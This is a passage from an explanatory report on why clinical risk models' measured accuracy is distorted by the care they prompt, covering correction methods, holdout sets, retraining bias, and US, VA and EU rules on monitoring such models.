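Ansari and colleagues derive a correction:

True PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the model on the event rate ÷ share of patients alerted)

The model's effect is the event rate with it minus the event rate without it, which in the example is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. The model flags 10% of patients and its observed PPV is 0.20, so its true PPV is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40. Unflagged patients who have events make up 2% of all patients. Dividing this by the event rate without the model gives the share of events that the model fails to flag, so the corrected sensitivity is 1 − (0.02 ÷ 0.06) = 0.67.

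Nobody observes the event rate the hospital would have had without the model. Last year's rate can replace it only if nothing else has changed. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the model's effect from the change in treatment. For the periods before and after the model's launch, they multiply the effect of the treatment on the patients who get it by the share of patients treated, then subtract the earlier result from the later one. If doctors in the example treated nobody before the launch, the earlier result is zero. Afterward they treat 10% of patients and lower those patients' risk by 20 percentage points, so the model's effect is −0.20 × 0.10 = −0.02.

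In a simulation of a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, while the uncorrected PPV was off by about 65% when the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points. But real doctors base some treatment decisions on things only they can see, which the simulated doctors never did. Such decisions threaten the method's first assumption, that the hospital knows how well the treatment works.

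If doctors treat the patients who look sickest, and the records do not capture how sick they look, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. A hospital that estimated a reduction of 10 points instead of 20 would calculate a PPV of 0.30 instead of 0.40. The error is smaller when alerts lead to fewer extra treatments. If only half of the flagged patients got treatment because of the alert, the same mistake would lower the calculated PPV by 0.05. A randomized trial avoids bias from unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients, but its patients may respond differently from those the model flags.

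The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, so that unflagged patients fare as they would have without it. This assumption fails if staff can see scores below the threshold, or if they relax when no alert appears. If nurses checked unflagged patients less often and 30 of the 900 had the event instead of 20, the corrected sensitivity would fall from 67% to 57%, although the model is no worse. Staff training that accompanies a launch, as at Kaiser Permanente, can also change the care of unflagged patients.

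So far, the correction works only for models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, not for sepsis models that update their scores every 15 minutes. An overseer can still calculate a rough range by dividing the observed PPV by the share of events that treatment fails to prevent. If treatment prevents between 10% and 50% of events among flagged patients, an observed PPV of 0.20 means a true PPV between 0.22 and 0.40.

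Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model while its alerts were live, so their PPVs may be too low. The same bias probably had little effect on the figures for VA's suicide list.

### Predictions that come true because of the response

The opposite error occurs when a prediction of a poor outcome leads doctors to give less care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To spare patients side effects, a medical center treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefit most from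 it.

Suppose that 100 patients have slow-growing tumors, and 70 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumors, and 40 of them survive with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. When the center treated everyone, 110 patients survived. When it used the model and withheld radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, 90 survived. The survival gap between the two groups widened, so the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.75. An overseer who tracked only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved, although 20 more patients had died.

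Whether a change in AUROC is good news therefore depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a simple case, in which the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
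| Treated no one | Treats patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated everyone | Treats only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated no one | Treats patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Treats only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The first row is closest to sepsis and deterioration alerts, which prompt extra care for high-risk patients. For these alerts, a fall in AUROC may be a sign of success. But hospitals rarely start from treating everyone or no one, and their patient population may change at the same time. The table can therefore help identify what to investigate, but it can't show whether a program works.

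The first row also shows how an alert could harm a patient without lowering the model's measured accuracy. If a high overdose risk score led a doctor to stop a patient's opioids, and the patient then overdosed on street drugs, the prediction would count as correct.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their simple case, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its launch has made no difference to patients. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. An overseer who requires constant calibration may therefore be requiring a program that prevents nothing. In practice, a small benefit may shift calibration too little to notice, so stable calibration does not prove that a program has failed.

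### Randomly withheld predictions

The most direct way to measure a model's accuracy is to keep hiding the scores of a few randomly chosen patients from their doctors, so that these patients get the care they would have had without the model. Their outcomes show how accurate the model is, and comparing them with everyone else's shows whether it helps. The hospital can't instead use patients whom doctors decided not to treat after seeing their scores, because the doctors had reasons for that decision.

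Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a model, hiding its output may put patients at risk. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, answer that scoring every patient can be less ethical than withholding scores from a group they call a holdout set. A model needs updating as patients and care change, and without data from patients whose care the scores didn't influence, the updated scores will be wrong for everyone. With a holdout set, only that group is disadvantaged.

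The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with high scores can take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Women in the holdout set would have no score, but their doctors could still prescribe aspirin on other grounds. The set must be large enough to produce an accurate new score without leaving too many women unscored. Under the paper's assumptions, the total harm from inaccurate and missing scores grows with the population to the power of 2/3. A population eight times as large has four times the total harm, so the harm per patient halves. A large health system like VA can therefore hold out a smaller share of its patients than a single hospital can.

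The ethical objection is stronger when there is better evidence that the alerts help. It is weak for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which no trial has shown to save lives, and much stronger for a system that has reduced deaths in a randomized trial.

A hospital also needs to know how many patients such a test requires. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula for detecting whether predictions change outcomes. They propose assigning predictions at random before a model is even trained. No hospital could tell doctors at random that patients are about to develop sepsis, but the formula also works if the hospital shows genuine alerts for only half of the flagged patients:

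Patients needed in each half = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the event rates in the two halves and d is the difference between them. In the worked example, the rates are 40% and 20%, so s is 0.6, d is 0.2, and the formula gives about 40 patients in each half. If treatment lowered the rate only from 40% to 38%, the formula would give about 4,600. Both numbers are too low, because the test would still miss a real effect about half the time. Doubling them would give about an 80% chance of detecting it.

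A small or rare effect can therefore go undetected for years. But an effect too small to detect in a large test distorts measured accuracy very little, unless the alerts help some patients and harm others in roughly equal measure. Gower-Winter and Krempl rule out this exception by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone.

### Tracking outcomes alone

Ansari and colleagues object to tracking patient outcomes instead of the model's accuracy, because outcomes are a poor guide to accuracy. An accurate model may not reduce deaths if doctors ignore it or no effective treatment exists, and deaths may fall because of the season or a new drug.

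Van Amsterdam and colleagues, by contrast, want overseers to pay more attention to outcomes and changes in treatment than to accuracy, since accuracy can stay high while patients suffer. The two positions are compatible because outcomes are better for deciding whether to keep a program, while accuracy is better for finding which part of it needs repair.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues favor judging outcomes with a cluster-randomized trial, in which some caregivers get the model and others do not. VA's staggered rollout of its opioid reviews used a similar idea. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that a trial can take years, by which time the patients and the model may have changed. A trial is therefore a sound basis for adopting a model, but it is slow for monitoring one already in use.

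### Adding treatment to the model

Another proposal is to add treatment to the model's inputs so that it predicts a lower risk for treated patients. This works only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded data are otherwise alike. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the model will associate the drug with bad outcomes and raise the predicted risk of anyone who receives it. When the drug then prevents the event, the prediction looks even less accurate than it would have without the treatment input.

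Balcarcel and colleagues describe a more careful version, called prediction under intervention, which uses causal methods to estimate a patient's risk under each treatment. A doctor could then see, for example, that a patient's risk is 40% without a treatment and 20% with it, which is more useful than a single number. Developers ideally need data from randomized trials to do this. Otherwise, they have to assume that the records contain every important factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

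### Sequential tests

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid withholding scores by monitoring only the patients who got standard care, because extra treatment has not altered their outcomes. Most of these patients have low scores, so the AUROC for this group does not represent the AUROC for all patients. Their test therefore checks whether the relationship between predicted and actual risk has changed. It adds up discrepancies until they are large enough to raise an alarm, as the cumulative charts used to detect drift do.

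The test is valid if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on the score and other recorded facts. It can also be valid if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% might have the event only 20% of the time, because doctors have picked out the sicker ones for treatment. If that figure later rises to 25% and the bias hasn't changed, the true risk for all patients with that score has also risen by five points. But if doctors have become worse at picking out the sicker patients, the same rise could occur with no change in the model's accuracy.

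Heavy reliance on the model can also delay the alarm. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. The test then took much longer to detect errors that mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of those patients remained untreated. Reliance on the model made little difference to detection time when the errors also affected low-risk patients.

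The researchers also tried the test on real records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the test raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model, while a version that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

The choice of what to monitor also matters. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts hospital readmission and prompts doctors to book a follow-up visit. They call these visits "interfering medical interventions" because the predictions do not confound anything in the strict statistical sense. A monitor that ignored the effect of the visits was the quickest to raise an alarm when accuracy fell for all patients, partly because the visits had already lowered the measured PPV, but it was among the slowest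 in some other situations.

Randomizing which patients got a follow-up visit sped up the detection of faults only in some cases. The most reliable approach was to look for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, and it worked about as well without randomization. A hospital may therefore be able to detect a fault without an experiment if its records contain the main reasons for doctors' decisions.

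Ansari and colleagues point out that these tests detect a change but do not estimate the model's current accuracy. Their own correction estimates it, but requires an estimate of the treatment effect. A hospital could use a sequential test as a routine alarm and withhold a small random share of scores to measure the model's accuracy. It could also use the withheld group to check the correction, because ordinary data cannot confirm the correction's assumptions.

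### Retraining on altered records

Retraining is a standard remedy for drift, but if a model appears inaccurate only because interventions worked, retraining can make its predictions worse. Each time staff prevent an event, the hospital stores a record of a patient who looked dangerously ill but came to no harm. A new model trained on those records will rate such patients as fairly safe. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to a health service that vaccinates widely against flu, sees few cases, and concludes it no longer needs to vaccinate.

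In the worked example, flagged patients have a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Suppose the hospital raises an alert at a predicted risk of 30%. After a year of treatment, it retrains the model, which now predicts a 20% risk for these patients and raises no alert. Doctors stop treating them, and 40% have the event. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats. Every second year, 20 more patients have the event than in the years with alerts.

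Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can make a model swing permanently between two predictions. The model can also settle on a score that correctly predicts the risk remaining after the treatment it prompts, which may be no better. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, prompting a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction would be exactly right year after year, but the patient would never get full treatment.

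In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used intensive care patients' records to simulate retraining a model that predicted death. They set its alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. One retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, even when acting on the alerts prevented only 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted. False alerts would rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive anyway. In the published version of the study, one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39% of its original value, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

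Prevented deaths probably explain only part of the decline. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged safe, and that these patients would die. If 10% of patients die, this adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the alerts prevent. The result therefore reflects the combined effects of using a model, and a hospital where staff keep watching unflagged patients might see a smaller decline.

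Vaid and colleagues tried marking the patients whose care the model had changed, and they also tried leaving them out, but neither approach fully restored the specificity. Leaving these patients out also removes many of the high-risk cases that a model could learn most from.

Using one model can make a hospital's records less reliable for training another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, then used the resulting records to train a new model that predicted death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct alerts prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. A hospital that retrains one model therefore needs to know which other models its staff were using when the records were created.

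If doctors withhold care because of a prediction, retraining exaggerates the predicted danger instead of hiding it. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a machine that takes over the work of the lungs only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with a past stem-cell transplant and severe lung failure a 9% chance, so doctors do not offer the machine. Similar patients die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. The machine may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital will never find out because none of them receives it.

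A hospital can avoid both errors by retraining on patients whose scores it withheld at random. It should also log which alerts staff acted on, since a later developer can't reconstruct this from the medical record. Feng and colleagues add that the hospital should use different patients for retraining and for monitoring, because using the same ones can invalidate the test. Continual retraining can also delay the alarm by correcting part of an error before the test has enough evidence to detect it. This correction helps if the retrained model is right, but if its data contain prevented events, the hospital needs data from the patients whose scores it withheld to show that the model's predictions have become too low.

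## Who must monitor these models

For most risk models in private US hospitals, no federal rule requires anyone to withhold scores, audit overrides or check for drift once the model is in use. These tasks all take money and staff, and the hospital decides whether to test the model and when to switch it off. VA has less freedom because a 2025 White House memo requires federal agencies to test and monitor AI that affects people's health.

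### The FDA's line between devices and exempt software

The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now reads the exemption. To qualify, the software must:

- not analyze medical images or signals, such as the tracing from a heart monitor
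- work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results
- offer recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software

A sepsis model can meet the first two conditions if it uses laboratory results and vital signs that nurses take periodically. But it fails the other two, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The presentation lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which grows when a clinician has no time to consider anything else.

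The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, and its commissioner presented the change as cutting unnecessary regulation. Under the 2022 version, software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition. National Law Review reports that the agency has removed most of that language, but the agency still considers urgency under the fourth condition, so sepsis alerts remain devices. The law firm Covington did not consider the revision a fundamental shift (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

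How the FDA regulates a model can depend on how far ahead the model predicts. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's heart attacks and similar events from a few familiar facts, such as weight and blood pressure. But it will treat the same software as a device if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The table matches four models with the FDA's closest examples. These matches are an inference, and the FDA could disagree.

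| Model | What it predicts | Nearest FDA example | FDA's position on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | Sepsis, usually hours ahead | Software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician | Device |
| Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor | Death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours | Software that predicts death in the hospital and guides immediate escalation of care | Device |
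| REACH VET | Suicide within 30 days | Software that predicts future heart attacks and similar events | No plan to enforce device rules |
| STORM | Overdose or suicide-related event within a year | The same | No plan to enforce device rules |

The last two matches are the least certain. In another of the FDA's examples, software that uses daily readings to predict hospital admission for heart failure is a device, although the FDA gives no time limit for the prediction. A clinician must also be able to review the basis for the result, which is hard when a model has 650 predictors, as REACH VET 2.0 does.

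FDA guidance does not bind companies or the agency, and practice has not followed it closely. CIDRAP described Bayesian Health's product, cleared in April 2026, as the first AI-based early warning system for sepsis to get FDA clearance. By then, hospitals had used the Epic Sepsis Model for about eight years, apparently without clearance. An overseer therefore can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a sepsis alert just because the agency considers such alerts to be devices.

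### What device status requires after a sale

Medical device makers must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, as well as some malfunctions. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report deaths and serious injuries. This system suits failures that staff can trace to a device, such as an infusion pump delivering the wrong dose. When a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, the result looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, and staff may never suspect the software. If the vendor and the hospital both regard the model as exempt, neither has a reason to file a report.

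These rules do not generally require anyone to keep measuring a model's sensitivity or PPV. The FDA can accept a plan for doing so as part of a clearance, as it did with Bayesian Health. That plan covers one product, and the company does the monitoring.

### The transparency rule and its repeal

A second federal rule concerns what vendors tell hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. Healthcare Dive reported that ONC finalized the rule in December 2023, which made developers disclose, among other things, a predictive tool's known risks and how they maintain it.

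Since January 2025, a rule has required developers to make 31 facts available about each predictive tool they supply with certified software, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "source attributes", also called a model card, include who paid for the tool, which data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule did not set a minimum accuracy, require hospitals to read the card or cover models that hospitals built for themselves.

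ONC has now repealed both duties. It proposed the repeal in December 2025 as part of a larger rule, known as HTI-5, and released the final version on October 26, 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), so developers still have to provide the model cards in early December. The final rule keeps the repeal of the model cards, but it removes only 14 of the certification program's 60 criteria, down from 34 in the proposal. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back.

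*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor drift and reduce risks. Some developers will continue this work because customers ask for it or because they want to sell a good product. A hospital that wants this work guaranteed will have to require it in the contract.

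ONC justified the repeal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Clinicians probably did rarely open the cards, but that is a weak reason for repeal. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital's purchasing and safety teams were the main readers, and that most of the public comments on the issue opposed the repeal. A committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis model needs to know how the vendor tested it, even if nurses never read the card.

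The argument about the FDA is weaker still, because the agency does not review many of the tools inside record software, and at least one tool it would count as a device has been widely used without clearance. However, for software to qualify as exempt, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm and which patients the data came from. This gives a vendor that claims the exemption a reason to publish much of what was on the card, but it is only a recommendation and does not cover monitoring after the sale.

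### What hospitals have to do

The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act does apply to hospitals that take federal money, which is nearly all of them. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. Vanderbilt's suicide model uses age, sex and race, so the rule covers it. A model that is equally inaccurate for everyone would raise no problem under the rule.

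Medicare also requires hospitals to run a program for improving the quality of care, but its conditions do not mention risk models. A hospital could satisfy them by tracking infections and falls.

The most specific advice for hospitals is voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advise hospitals to set up a governing body for AI, test tools for bias, monitor the tools' quality after launch and report safety events confidentially. They also advise closer monitoring of tools that have more influence on patients' care.

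The Joint Commission has power over hospitals because many of them use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. But it did not make this guidance a condition of accreditation, so hospitals can ignore it without risking their accreditation. The guidance also advises hospitals to get information about testing and bias from their vendors. Hospitals with little bargaining power will find this harder once the model card requirement ends.

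### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that made their patient-record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

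The results ONC published from the association's 2024 survey are higher. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after launch.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that use predictive models | 65% | 71% |
| Of those, tested for accuracy | 61% | 82% |
| Of those, tested for bias | 44% | 74% |

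A rise of 30 percentage points in bias testing within a year would be remarkable. The upcoming transparency rule may have prompted some of it, and hospitals were setting up AI committees at the time. Differences in the questions or in who answered may also explain part of the increase. Hospitals reported on their own conduct in both years, and most people filling in such a form would prefer to answer yes.

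"Tested for accuracy" can also mean different things. One hospital may have run a model silently for nine months, as MetroHealth did, while another may have looked once at an AUROC in a vendor's report. Even two careful hospitals could reach opposite conclusions about the same software if one counted each stay once and the other evaluated the scores hour by hour. Overseers would learn much more if surveys collected each model's PPV at the threshold in use and the date of its last test.

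### Why hospitals with less money test less

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models. Testing requires someone to extract the stored scores, determine which patients had the event, and know enough statistics to avoid the mistakes described in earlier sections. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who can do this. The cost depends little on the number of beds, so a system with nine hospitals can share one team, while an independent rural hospital has to pay for a whole team or do without one.

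Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 stays a year and 3% of them, or 60, involve sepsis. If the model flags 36 of those cases, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could easily be between 48% and 72%. The hospital would need more than three years to collect the 200 cases that Van Calster and colleagues recommend for a calibration plot, and the model, the patients or the treatment might change in that time.

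Developers and researchers mostly work with data from large academic centers. Rural hospitals and those that serve poor patients differ most from these centers, so they have the most reason to doubt that a published result applies to them, but their patients are the least likely to be protected by a local test. Pooling data would help, since ten similar hospitals with 60 sepsis cases a year each would have 600 together. They would still need to use the same definition of sepsis and find someone to run the analysis.

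### VA's duties under the White House memo

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo directs agencies to remove needless bureaucratic obstacles to using AI, and it sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

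| What an agency must do | What it could mean for REACH VET or STORM |
|---|---|
| Test the system before using it | Score recent patients silently and compare the scores with what happened to them |
| Write an impact assessment | State the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the possible harms, such as the loss of pain treatment |
| Monitor the system in use | Look for calibration drift and for changes in patients or record-keeping |
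| Train staff and keep people in charge | Make sure that clinicians know how often the flag is wrong |
| Offer human review or an appeal where appropriate | Let a patient challenge a decision that followed from a high score |

The memo does not set a testing schedule or a minimum accuracy for models. VA could meet the monitoring duty by tracking the AUROC alone, which would have missed the drift in its kidney-injury models. The memo also does not require an agency to show that people are better off.

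The right to appeal is hard to apply to these models. A veteran whose doctor stops an opioid prescription after a case review has a decision to appeal, although he may not know that a score prompted the review. A veteran whom REACH VET leaves off its list has nothing to appeal, because she receives no decision or notice, even if the model underestimated her risk.

The minimum practices apply only to systems that VA labels high-impact. VA's 2025 inventory lists 367 uses of AI and classes 215 of them as high-impact, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). REACH VET and STORM should both qualify, because the memo presumes that AI used to assess patients' risk is high-impact. An agency can argue against the presumption in a particular case, for example by saying that a clinician makes the real decision. That would be a poor argument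 for REACH VET, because the model alone determines which veterans are on the list, and clinicians decide only what to do for them. Anyone overseeing the two programs should check how the inventory labels them.

### What VA's watchdogs have examined

When GAO reviewed REACH VET in 2022, VA's Office of Mental Health and Suicide Prevention was responsible both for making sure that facilities carried out the program and for evaluating VA's mental health services and policies. Having one office do both is efficient, since its staff know the data, but it gives them an interest in favorable results. That interest does not appear to have led them to hide bad news, because VA researchers, including some who had worked on the program, published the finding that suicides had not detectably fallen.

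GAO reviewed REACH VET because a 2019 law on veterans' mental health required it to examine how VA manages veterans at high risk of suicide. GAO staff read VA's policies and studies and interviewed officials at seven facilities. They also compared the model's lists with clinicians' high-risk flags, but could not tell from this whether the additional veterans the model identified were in more danger than those it left out. GAO described the program and made no recommendations. VA told GAO that more studies would follow, including one on reaching veterans who seem to be disengaging from VA care.

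VA's Inspector General has also visited medical facilities to check their suicide prevention work. Inspectors can tell whether a facility follows the required steps, but its monthly list is too short for them to judge the model from local results.

A 2026 report by the Inspector General shows that VA's safety reports reveal little about AI. The report is about chatbots, but its findings on reporting apply more widely. VA staff send about 180,000 reports of errors and near misses a year to a system shared with the military's health agency. The Inspector General searched these reports for mentions of AI and found none, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026). The system had no category for AI, so a safety manager would have filed a problem under its result, such as a wrong dose. VA's patient safety center asked in 2025 for AI to be added to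 the list of causes, but VA moved to add a category only after the Inspector General raised the matter in January 2026. VA aims to include AI risks in its patient safety programs by April 2027.

A new category will help with errors that staff can see, such as a list that fails to arrive, but much less with risk models' most serious errors, which are failures to flag patients. When a veteran who was not on the list dies by suicide, staff have no reason to connect the death with a model. To find such cases, VA has to start with the deaths and then check the veterans' risk scores, as Harris and colleagues did.

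### Who can switch a model off

A clinician can override an alert but usually can't stop the system from sending more. In a private hospital, management or a committee decides whether to do that. A hospital can act quickly, as the University of Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020. A sensible approach would be to name someone who can pause alerts at night or on a weekend, and to agree beforehand what should prompt a pause, such as a doubling of the daily number of alerts.

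A vendor can release a better version of a model but may let customers keep using the old one. More than 100 organizations were still running version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in August 2025, three years after version 2 came out.

The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. The 2016 law also lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring exempt software back under device rules by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The Secretary must first give notice and take comments, so this power is too slow to help in an emergency. Both powers require evidence of harm, and regulators are unlikely to get that evidence if nobody has to collect it.

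VA has a stronger obligation because the White House memo requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can grant one if compliance would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work. VA could make that case for REACH VET, since switching off the model would end thousands of calls a month to people who need help.

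### Hospitals in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, unlike US rules, puts monitoring duties directly on hospitals that use high-risk AI. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that has reason to think the system endangers patients must stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities. These duties have not started. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until August 2, 2028 (from August 2027) for AI in medical devices, which would include most sepsis alerts, and until December 2, 2027 (from August 2026) for other high-risk uses, such as emergency triage. The Act does not set a numerical minimum for accuracy, so European hospitals will also have to set their own limits on missed cases.

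### The case for stricter duties

It took a university with its own data scientists to show how many cases version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model missed, and by then hundreds of hospitals were using it. A requirement to publish local results would probably have revealed this sooner. Market pressure was weak because buyers could not see how the model performed at other hospitals, and patients whose sepsis it missed did not know it existed.

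Without a clear duty, each party can also say that another is responsible. Epic answered Michigan's study by saying that the hospital could have chosen a higher threshold. A hospital can reply that it bought the model from a company that claimed to have tested it. ONC has left the question to the FDA, but the FDA's guidance exempts some models from its oversight, and others lack FDA clearance. The vendor knows how the model works and the hospital knows its patients and its threshold, so neither can judge the system's performance without the other's information.

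Nonalgorithmic shows what checking can reveal, using a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records released after a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over late decisions and apparently wrong denials, among other problems. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%, approving 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI may not have been wrong about those 22, since its role may have been to pass doubtful requests to a person. The public can discuss these figures only because the government required someone to record them, and no comparable records exist for most hospital alerts.

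### The case against them

Compliance costs money, and developers may pass the cost on to hospitals or spend less on improving their products. ONC expects HTI-5 to save $108 million a year, or $1.55 billion in total at today's value. That estimate covers all 21 criteria the rule removed or revised, so it does not isolate the cost of the model cards. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that developers will have more time for hospitals' needs and that lower barriers will bring in more competitors. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed the rule in general terms. A small company with one good model may find the paperwork harder to handle than Epic does.

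Delaying a system for further review can also harm patients. If an alert system prevents deaths, each additional month of review means that some patients die whom it would have saved, although nobody can identify them. This argument against delay is strong for the early warning system that lowered in-hospital mortality in a randomized trial of 74 hospital units, but much weaker for a sepsis model that no trial has shown to save lives.

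A badly designed rule could lead hospitals to abandon useful tools. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model would have failed almost any accuracy standard at Michigan, yet patients at MetroHealth got antibiotics sooner when staff saw its alerts. A minimum PPV would also penalize hospitals that prevent the events their models predict, since each prevented case counts as a false alarm. A small hospital required to test its model or turn it off would often turn it off. That may matter little if the hospital can use a simple score such as NEWS, which did better than Epic's deterioration index in a large comparison, but other models may have no substitute.

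These objections apply more to fixed accuracy standards and long reviews before launch than to a duty to measure and publish. The duty would also cost less if it fell mainly on vendors. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model was in 731 hospitals by August 2025, so one analysis by Epic could replace hundreds of local ones. Each hospital would have to send Epic its threshold, the number of patients flagged and the number who developed sepsis under a common definition. Epic could then publish sensitivity and PPV for groups of similar hospitals, and an outside body could audit a sample of the records. A rural hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year would then have figures from similar hospitals to compare with its own.
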